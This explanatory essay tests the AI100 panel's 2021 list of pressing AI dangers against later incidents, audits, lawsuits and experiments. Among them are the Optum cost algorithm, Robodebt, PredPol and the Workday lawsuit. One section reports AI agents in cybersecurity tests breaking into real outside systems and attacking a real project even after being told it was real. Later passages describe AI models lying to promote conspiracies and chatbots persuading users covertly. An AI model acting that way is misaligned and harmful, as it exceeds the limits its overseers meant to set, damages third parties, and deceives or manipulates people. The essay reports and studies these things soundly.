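# The AI100 panel's 2021 answer on the most pressing dangers of AI

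## What the 2021 panel said and did not say

Stanford University hosts the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term assessment of artificial intelligence and its effects on people. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, proposed it to the university in early 2014. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) sets out the plan, in which a Standing Committee with rotating members appoints a panel of experts every five years to write a public report on the state of the field. The first panel reported in September 2016 and the second in September 2021.

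A 17-person panel led by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote AI100's second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). The panel included engineers, legal scholars, sociologists, a philosopher and LinkedIn's principal economist. They could not meet in person because of the pandemic. The Standing Committee gave them twelve "standing questions", meant to be reusable by later panels, and two more that grew out of workshops it had funded in 2019. Their answer to the tenth standing question, AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021), usually called SQ10, runs to about three pages and 18 footnotes.

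SQ10 is expert judgement, argued from cases. The panel gives no vote tally, probabilities or dates, and does not explain how its members weighed one danger against another. In Axios' *When AI breaks bad* (2021), panel member Toby Walsh likened AI100 to the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Both involve recurring reviews by specialists, but IPCC reports attach graded terms of confidence to their findings and SQ10 does not. For Amazon's recruiting tool, a résumé screener, a health algorithm and a skin cancer detector, SQ10's footnotes cite news stories rather than research papers.

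The Standing Committee influenced the answers, though it did not write them. It titled its instructions to the panel "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life", and its two workshops covered AI in caregiving and predictions about people in settings such as lending. Its members also commented on drafts, down to "detailed word choices", and the AI100 panel thanked the committee's chair, Peter Stone, for helping to work through differences of opinion. SQ10 was therefore negotiated, and it may focus on harms in daily life partly because the panel was assigned that theme.

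### The answer in order

The panel begins by saying that as AI succeeds and becomes useful in more places, misuse, overuse and deliberate abuse of it spread too. The introduction briefly mentions losing control of AI systems and machines that spy and kill, then turns to the dangers covered in the rest of the answer.

The panel lists techno-solutionism first, and it is the only danger the panel calls "one of the most pressing". Techno-solutionism is the belief that a technology can cure social problems when it is only a tool. The panel argues that as AI improves, people are tempted to let it make more decisions, and that solving a small problem this way creates a larger one. For instance, software that streamlines social services can become rigid and shut out migrants and others who "fall between the cracks". The panel's main example is Amazon, which discarded a recruiting tool in 2018 because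 the tool had learned from past hiring data and was systematically biased against women.

The AI100 panel also describes a feedback loop in which users with biased habits pick biased results, a recommendation system learns from their choices, and its next results deepen the bias. The panel illustrates this with Google's PageRank, which is a poor example because it scores web pages by the links between them rather than by what users do. The loop is plausible for systems that do learn from engagement.

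In the same passage, the panel makes a broader but weaker argument that all technology comes from a biased system, and so "a creation is limited by the limitations of its creator". That argument applies equally to human officials, who come from the same society. An employer or a court needs to know whether the software does better or worse than the people it would replace. AI100's earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), was more hopeful on this point. It allowed that algorithms might make less biased decisions than a typical person, though it called keeping bias out of the data a deep technical challenge.

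The panel's next section, "Dangers of Adopting a Statistical Perspective on Justice", covers two failures. The first is that historical data carry past discrimination into new decisions, as when predictive policing software disproportionately projected crime in poorer and less white districts. The second is that people mistake probabilities for facts. A court may treat a defendant's risk score as a near certainty when it is only an estimate. The panel doubts that stating a confidence level beside the score would fix this, because the court might not use that information well.

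Bias can also enter through a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. An audit of one résumé-screening tool found that the two factors it linked most strongly to good job performance were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Among European borrowers, whether people use a Mac or a PC and whether their email address includes their name correlate with loan risk, and both reflect affluence. Such software can discriminate even when it has no data field for race or sex. The AI100 panel adds that where firms keep the data and the algorithm secret, a rejected applicant lacks the information to bring a legal claim, and gaps in case law make Title VII, the main US statute on employment discrimination, very hard to apply.

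The panel spends one paragraph on disinformation, which is false or misleading material that someone spreads in order to deceive. That paragraph has the strongest language in SQ10 ("a tool for fascism") and the least support. It names no election, campaign or fake video, and its footnotes cite two research reports. The panel argues that deepfakes (realistic images, audio clips or videos of a person that AI has made or altered) and bots that fake a consensus together erode trust, until people lose their sense that there is an objective truth. Arguments about what is real then become arguments about who gets to decide, and the outcome often serves entrenched interests. The panel asserts that people already use AI in this way, but it describes the threat to democracy only as potential.

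The medical passage is more concrete. Companies tend to build one system, such as a predictor of which patients will deteriorate, and sell it to many buyers. Such systems often fail on data unlike the data they were trained on. The predictor can become less accurate when a hospital orders its tests differently or as medical practice changes. Clinicians are badly placed to notice, and they alternate between ignoring the system and trusting it when it is wrong. The panel expects the most harm to fall on patients whom medicine already serves poorly. One of its examples is an algorithm that beat doctors at spotting melanoma but was trained mostly on images of light-skinned people. Five-year survival with melanoma is already 17 percentage points lower for Black Americans. The harm in this example is a conjecture, since the panel cites no measured error in Black patients, but measurements do exist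 for its other example.

### How a cost prediction shuts out sick patients

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that places are limited, so the systems use software to pick the patients who would benefit most. The designers of one widely used product, which the panel calls Optum, excluded race from the calculation and used each patient's predicted future cost as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. By the panel's figure, Black patients with equal medical needs cost $1,800 less a year.

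Suppose a programme enrols everyone whose predicted cost for next year is $10,000 or more. The threshold is invented, and for simplicity the example applies the average gap of $1,800 to every patient. Of two equally sick patients, the white patient will cost $11,000 and the Black patient $9,200. If the software predicts both costs exactly, the programme will enrol only the white patient.

More generally, let *n* be a patient's need, measured as the yearly cost of a white patient who is equally sick. White patients enter the programme when *n* ≥ 10,000, but Black patients enter only when *n* − 1,800 ≥ 10,000, or *n* ≥ 11,800. Patients whose need is at least 10,000 but below 11,800 therefore get help if they are white but not if they are Black. Changing the threshold moves this band without narrowing it, so it doesn't make the programme fairer, and neither does predicting cost more accurately.

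The original study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), supports this mechanism. It found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Their explanation is that unequal access to care holds down spending on Black patients, so a low predicted cost can reflect either poor access or good health.

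The panel wrongly describes cost as a "feature" that served as a proxy for race. Cost was what the software predicted, as a proxy for illness. The difference matters to anyone repairing such a system, who might otherwise try to delete cost as a suspect input. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus call deleting suspect inputs "fairness through unawareness" in a *Nature* comment that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The software's designers had already done this with race, and it had not worked.

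Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the algorithm's manufacturer found the same bias when it checked records of over 3.5 million patients from across the country. It then collaborated with the research team on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and chronic illness, which cut the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure. This counts against the panel's gloomy line about creations and their creators, since the same firm measured the fault and helped to remove most of it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes Obermeyer and colleagues' caution that they had examined one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's check addresses the concern about the single centre, but it does not show how many other products share the flaw.

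### Loss of control and existential risk

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Loss of control might lead to such a catastrophe, but it does not have to. For example, a trading program that its owners cannot stop for an hour is out of control but does not endanger humanity.

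The panel never mentions existential risk in SQ10, or general AI, meaning a system with the flexibility of human intelligence. It devotes one sentence to control, writing that as AI systems grow more capable and society builds them into its infrastructure, the implications of "losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". The next sentence points to research on making AI less reliant on explicit objectives, which are "easily misspecified". An objective is misspecified when its written form differs from what its designers want, so that a system does harm by pursuing it well. The health algorithm is a modest example, since its users wanted to find need and its designers specified cost. The panel does not make this connection, which would have tied its remark about control to the best-documented example in the answer.

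The panel then turns to machines that can "spy and even kill at scale", which it calls "a particularly visible danger", but it adds that "there are many other important and subtler dangers at present."

Ranking loss of control below biased hiring software is an inference from the order of topics and the space given to each, since the panel made no such ranking in those lines. Loss of control got one sentence, while bias got many paragraphs. The short summary of SQ10 at the front of the report omits loss of control, along with the spying and killing machines. The panel's use of military AI as a case study in its answer on government partly explains the omission of weapons.

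The most likely explanation for why the panel did not call loss of control a pressing danger is its view of general AI. In AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, the panel judged the methods of the day "still far from producing fully general AI systems". It added that AI might never gain common sense or general intelligence without a tighter coupling to the physical world. That answer covers techniques and does not discuss dangers. If the members thought that only a general system could escape human control, they may not have called the danger pressing because such a system was still far off. Axios made a similar point at the time, noting that ultra-intelligent machines would require AI far more capable than anything yet built. The panel did not give this reason in either answer, so the explanation is an inference.

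AI100's *Conclusions* (2021) is consistent with that reading. The downsides it lists are deepfakes, unaccountable algorithms and biased historical data. It comes closest to discussing control in its advice to researchers that "complete autonomy is not the eventual goal for AI systems".

In 2014 Horvitz had already listed "Loss of control of AI systems" among 18 topics for AI100 to study. He had asked whether superintelligent machines that ignore human wishes were possible, how they might arise and what could make them less likely, and he wanted the fears examined even if they proved unwarranted. The 2016 panel discussed these fears only briefly and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It saw no race of superhuman robots on the horizon and thought one was probably impossible. It also thought near-term systems were unlikely to choose to harm people. Barbara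 Grosz, who had chaired the Standing Committee, and Stone, who had chaired the panel, defended this approach in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018). They wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction", and that the panel had deliberately given little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Compared with that, the 2021 sentence is a small step towards concern. The 2021 panel published notes on the text of the 2016 report, including one on a phrase two sentences after the line about an imminent threat and another on the sentence just before the one about superhuman robots. It let both denials stand without comment. Elsewhere in the notes, the panel mentions Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's most widely used textbook, and the problem of giving powerful AI objectives that agree with human values. It suggests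 that keeping such systems "under humanity's control" may begin with building AI to augment people and not to replace them. So the panel knew about the problem and did not dismiss it, but gave its space to harms that it regarded as "no longer hypothetical". That focus matches what Littman said in *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021), an article in the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald, where he described public conversation shifting from excitement about AI to concern about its fair and ethical use.

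### Four tests for the answer

In SQ10, the panel named dangers that it considered pressing in 2021. It gave no rate, deadline or level of harm, so later events cannot prove the answer right or wrong as they can a dated forecast. Readers can still assess the answer against later evidence by asking four questions.

1. Were its dangers real? This asks whether people came to harm in the ways the panel described, and often enough to matter. A tool that a company scrapped shows only that the harm was possible.
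2. Were its mechanisms right? A danger can be real for reasons other than the ones the panel gave. Fake videos may circulate widely, for example, and yet do little to what people believe.
3. What did it leave out? It is fair to hold an omission against the panel if the members could have known of the danger in 2021. Loss of control qualifies, since it stood in AI100's own founding memo.
4. Was its emphasis right? This is the hardest to judge, because "pressing" mixes how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it might come. The panel could have been right to give bias the most room in 2021 even if another danger had overtaken it five years later.

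## What incidents and audits have shown since

Incident databases seem a natural place to check whether the panel's dangers were real. The best known is the AI Incident Database, an open archive of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearbook from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the database's total for 2025 as a record 362 incidents. Its chapter *Responsible AI* (2026) gives 233 for 2024 and fewer than 100 for every year before 2022. Reported incidents therefore more than tripled between 2021, when the panel wrote, and 2025.

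MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the entries by type. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. The tracker also reports that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share blamed on weak or fragile systems fell. These trends suggest a shift towards deliberate abuse and away from the failures that fill most of SQ10, though a category's share can fall even as its number of incidents grows. For example, a category with 40 of 90 incidents in one year and 80 of 362 in a later one would have halved its share and doubled its count.

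The totals also can't be used to rank one danger above another. The number of reports about a danger is roughly the product of how much people use the systems, how often that use does harm, and how likely a harm is to reach the press and then the database. Nobody has a measure of total use to divide by, so the rise from 233 to 362 could come entirely from wider use at a constant level of risk. *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025), the previous year's edition of the chapter, attributed the 2024 increase to both wider use and greater public awareness.

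Press coverage also shapes the count. The database's editors review submissions by hand, and their entries lean towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, runs a monitor that gathers news automatically in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. Totals for past years also change. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) found 265 incidents listed for 2024 as of July 2025. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) says that the entries are public allegations and that the database does not independently adjudicate each one.

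The counts also don't show how severe each incident was. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) names two notable entries, a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering and the use of AI in US prisons to monitor inmates' calls. Journalists can easily see a fake video, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software played a part. The counts therefore probably understate the dangers that SQ10 discussed at most length, and inquiries, audits and court cases are better evidence on those.

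### Robodebt and techno-solutionism

Australia's Robodebt scheme closely fits the panel's warning about automated social services. From 2015 to 2019 the government used software to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The tax office had a figure for each person's annual income, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Where this exceeded the declared income, the government demanded repayment unless the recipient could prove the debt wrong.

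Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. The software then counts A$13,000 as undeclared income in the months when the person earned nothing.

The government conceded in court in 2019 that it could not lawfully raise debts this way. By then it had pursued about 433,000 people for more than A$1.7 billion. A royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard evidence from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

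Dividing by 26 is not AI in any useful sense. The software learned nothing from data, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt still supports the panel's argument, because the warning about techno-solutionism concerns institutions. Officials removed the human checks that had caught such errors and put the burden of proof on people with little money or time. But the case also counts against treating the danger as peculiar to AI. The commission blamed ministers and public servants, some of whom had known of legal advice against the scheme, and a more capable program run by the same people could have done the same damage. The scheme had also ended before the panel wrote, so the inquiry confirmed a danger that already existed in 2021.

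### Predictive policing

The panel's evidence on policing came from *To predict and serve?*, a 2016 article by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The article reports a simulation, although SQ10 calls it a case study of a US city. Lum and Isaac took the published algorithm behind PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, and ran it on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared the results with an estimate of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across the city, while the police records clustered in a few poor and mostly non-white areas. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to those areas and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

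The feedback loop arises because police find most drug crime where they look for it. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a year, and police record half of the offences where they patrol and a tenth elsewhere. If last year's records happen to show 12 offences in the first district and 10 in the second, the software sends the patrols to the first, and this year's records will show 50 and 10. The gap has grown from 2 to 40 although actual crime is the same in both districts, and the software has no data that could correct it. Lum and Isaac tested a milder version, in which recorded crime rose by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers. The algorithm's predictions for the places it had already picked rose increasingly far above those for other places.

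The feedback loop weakens when crime records do not depend on patrols. Victims of burglary and car theft call the police wherever they live, and PredPol's makers said their product relied on such reports and excluded drug crime. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, the PredPol co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed human analysts. The trial could detect only bias that the software added to existing practice. In December 2021 the news sites The Markup and Gizmodo published an analysis of 5.9 million PredPol predictions, which were less frequent in neighbourhoods with more white residents.

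In 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the crime-prediction software made in 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a percent. That doesn't prove the software did worse than chance, since most blocks see no crime on most shifts, but such inaccurate predictions were of little use to a patrol officer. The panel had worried that people would mistake such predictions for facts, but Plainfield's police hardly used theirs and dropped the product. Its maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

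### Hiring software in court

A lawsuit in California is testing SQ10's claim that US discrimination law is very hard to apply to algorithms. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the personnel-software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time, according to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Some of the rejections allegedly came within hours.

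In July 2024 the court held that Workday could be liable under Title VII as an agent of the employers, even though it was not the employer in any of these cases. The court wrote that separating software from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", in a passage quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but allowed claims of disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group, regardless of intent.

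Two rulings in 2026 widened the case. In March, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age, as HR Dive (2026) reported. In June, she let a disability claim proceed on the theory that the software picks up "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in a person's work history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The claim makes the same argument about proxies as the panel did. Workday denies the claim and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

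Proof has been harder to come by than permission to sue. In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim together, a step with what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called a "low bar". Workday had speculated that the group might run to hundreds of millions of people. Her order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* replied that "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse the wider class action that the plaintiffs had requested in September. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its case:

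- There is no evidence that the software scored or screened most of the people who joined.
- The data that the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and their expert gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it looks, because rejection is the usual result with or without AI. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. One therefore cannot detect a difference from stories of rejection. That would require comparing success rates between groups, with the feature on and off. The missing age data, however, are a serious problem for the plaintiffs.

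Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far the panel seems to have been too pessimistic about the law itself, at least in one district judge's court, but right that information is hard to get. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. Claims Journal reports that such suits remain few, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing when employers use AI.

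### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

The panel's example of a medical product sold to many buyers was a predictor of which patients will deteriorate. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record systems, sold one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In June 2021, three months before SQ10 appeared, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's product. They tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by patients whose data Epic had not used to develop it.

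Wong's Michigan team measured how often Epic's model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. They found 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected by chance. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have faced about eight alarms for each case it caught. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or about two-thirds.

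This is the failure to generalise that the panel described. A second Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in 2024, points to a subtler fault. The Epic model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over whole hospital stays, but only 62% of the time using scores given before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using those given before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have drawn much of its accuracy from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and by then a warning is of little use.

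Epic overhauled the product in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed the model's definition of sepsis, made the model depend less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The last change moves away from selling every buyer the same system, which the panel had criticised. Neither Michigan study measured whether patients died because of the model, so the evidence of poor performance is stronger than the evidence of harm.

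### Deepfakes in elections, fraud and sexual abuse

Fear of election deepfakes peaked in 2024. That January, with many large elections ahead, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Reuel found examples of AI election misinformation in more than a dozen countries and on over ten platforms that year, but noted that many people had expected a greater effect. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

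These measurements leave part of SQ10 untested. Meta had an interest in a low number, and a small share of posts could still matter in a close race. The panel's main fear was a slow loss of trust in any shared truth, which counting fakes does not measure. Chatbots can also misinform voters without anyone trying to deceive them. Before the US midterms of November 2026, a nonprofit tested seven chatbots, and NPR reported that 14% of their October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date.

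Fraud has grown more clearly. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes a steady rise in incidents such as deepfake-enabled scams. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about US$25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Stanford HAI recounts that fraudsters in China posed as the actor Jin Dong in fake videos, and that one woman nearly divorced her husband over her supposed relationship with the actor. SQ10 mentions criminals who manipulate people "for economic gain" and then returns to politics. Fraud works best on victims who still believe what they see, so it does not depend on a collapse of public trust.

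SQ10 does not mention sexual deepfakes. Reuel describes the case of Elliston Berry, a 15-year-old in Texas whose classmate used a clothes-removal app to make fake nude pictures of her and her friends and spread them on social media. The panel could have known of this danger, because in 2019 the security company Deeptrace had found that 96% of the deepfake videos it could locate online were non-consensual pornography. The panel's account of deepfakes, in which lies displace the truth, also does not explain this harm, because such a picture can humiliate its subject even when everyone knows it is fake.

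Lawmakers have since acted faster on AI-generated sexual imagery than on most of the dangers that SQ10 did name. An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that added this ban to the AI Act, also delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including hiring software, until December 2027 at the earliest.

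### AI agents that entered real systems

The panel devoted one sentence to losing control, and concrete cases emerged in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models, working as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. OpenAI, Meta and Google have also disclosed or confirmed that their models got into real outside systems during tests.

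Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned in an assessment published in September. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Breaking into a company's systems is harmful in itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case from July in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

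The developers had assigned the models to attack computer systems, and the institute had switched off safeguards that normally restrict such work, so this does not show that a model in ordinary use would attack a stranger unprompted. But mistaking the target for a simulation does not fully explain the attacks. When the institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, though when asked separately it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often wrote that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

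These were failures to direct AI systems, and there is no sign that people lost the ability to stop them. The models pursued an assigned goal past limits that their developers had meant to set, which fits the panel's remark about "easily misspecified" objectives better than the idea of machines seizing power. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to such tests because it exempts research.

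## What experiments on people have found

Several of the panel's claims in SQ10 concern how people respond to AI. The panel said that courts may mistake a probability for a fact, that an "aura of neutrality" leads people to accept biased systems, and that AI can manipulate opinion. Settling these claims requires knowing what people would have done without the AI, which incident reports and lawsuits rarely reveal. Randomised experiments can show this by supplying the AI in some cases and withholding it in others.

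### Risk scores before a judge

The most direct test of the claim about courts was a trial that Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the design. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a newly arrested person's criminal history and age to rate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, each on a six-point scale, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying in advance. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, flag and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Staff numbered cases in order of arrival, so the assignment was effectively random.

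In the first 1,891 cases that Imai's team analysed, seeing the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrestees did next. There were hints that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky. If the judge had treated the scores as near certainties, decisions made with and without the PSA would have diverged wherever the judge's own assessment differed from the formula's.

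Whether the score improved decisions is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, addresses this by comparing the randomly assigned groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases and the judge sets cash bail in 300 of them. Of the 700 people released on a signature bond in each group, 200 miss court or reoffend without the score, and 180 do with it. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would miss court or reoffend on a signature bond, so the score must have led the judge to set bail for 20 more of them and 20 fewer of the others. The researchers found no such improvement in the real data. They also estimated that automatically following the algorithm's recommendations would have produced worse decisions than the judge's.

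These results count against the panel's fear that people will trust scores blindly, but they come from a narrow setting. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the original analysis covered only one judge. The panel was also writing about sentencing, where the evidence is less reassuring. In a study that was not a randomised trial, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that risk scores in Virginia changed the sentences judges gave, though judges often departed from the recommendations. They detected no improvement in public safety and no drop in imprisonment, and racial disparities grew in the courts that seemed to use the scores most. The scores brought no measurable benefit in either place, which fits the panel's warning about techno-solutionism better than its warning about false certainty.

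### Biased advice about job applicants

People deferred to AI much more when choosing between job applicants. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues asked 528 people to pick candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers matched the résumés for quality and signalled race through names and membership of affinity groups. Participants who saw no recommendations, or racially neutral ones, chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants picked its candidates up to 90% of the time.

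The simulated bias was plausible. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an earlier test by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models screening résumés favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases.

However, the 90% figure is the top of a range, not an average. The candidates were also equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by following the AI's recommendation. The experiment suggests that giving a person the final decision is a weak safeguard when candidates are similarly qualified. It does not show that people would pass over a clearly better applicant on an AI's advice, or that recruiters who face the consequences of their choices would defer as much.

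The panel explained such deference by saying that people think of algorithms as neutral. Wilson's team found that even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could be swayed by them, so deference does not always depend on trust. Other experiments support the panel more directly. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that the researchers Lu and Tormala found people more open to an opposing political argument when they believed an AI had written it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) summarises 2025 research that attributes this openness to people seeing chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them.

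### Persuasion in open and covert conversations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either an AI or a human persuader, and the researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

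The human side had every encouragement. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Many then returned for a second attempt after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved people further than any group of humans did:

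| Persuader | Shift in views compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (six models) | about 12.9 |

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied the coached debaters.

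In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much, but participants had only £1 at stake.

The panel had expected AI to manipulate people through fake videos and bots that feign consensus. In these experiments, AI persuaded people by supplying a great many claims, and participants were poor judges of whether those claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of falsehoods on 3,996 Americans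 who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. AI models permitted to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the rise, and instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies. The panel was right that AI can spread false beliefs, though developers have some control over how well it does so.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent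 to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Both studies found AI persuasive in open conversation, but they differed in how much argument people encountered. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an older distinction from political science, in which a person must first receive a message and then accept it. Hackenburg's team paid people to sit through the message, so their results mostly measure acceptance. The covert chatbot had to wait for its user to raise the policy. If only one user in 20 ever did so at any length, and those users moved as far as people in the open conversation, the average across all users would be about 1 point, even though the arguments were just as powerful for those who encountered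 them.

That figure of one in 20 is invented, and other explanations are possible. Covert arguments may be weaker, since a chatbot that must hide its purpose cannot argue its case for 15 minutes. Some of their effect may also have faded during the eight weeks, whereas the open conversation came at the end. The comparison changes all these things at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

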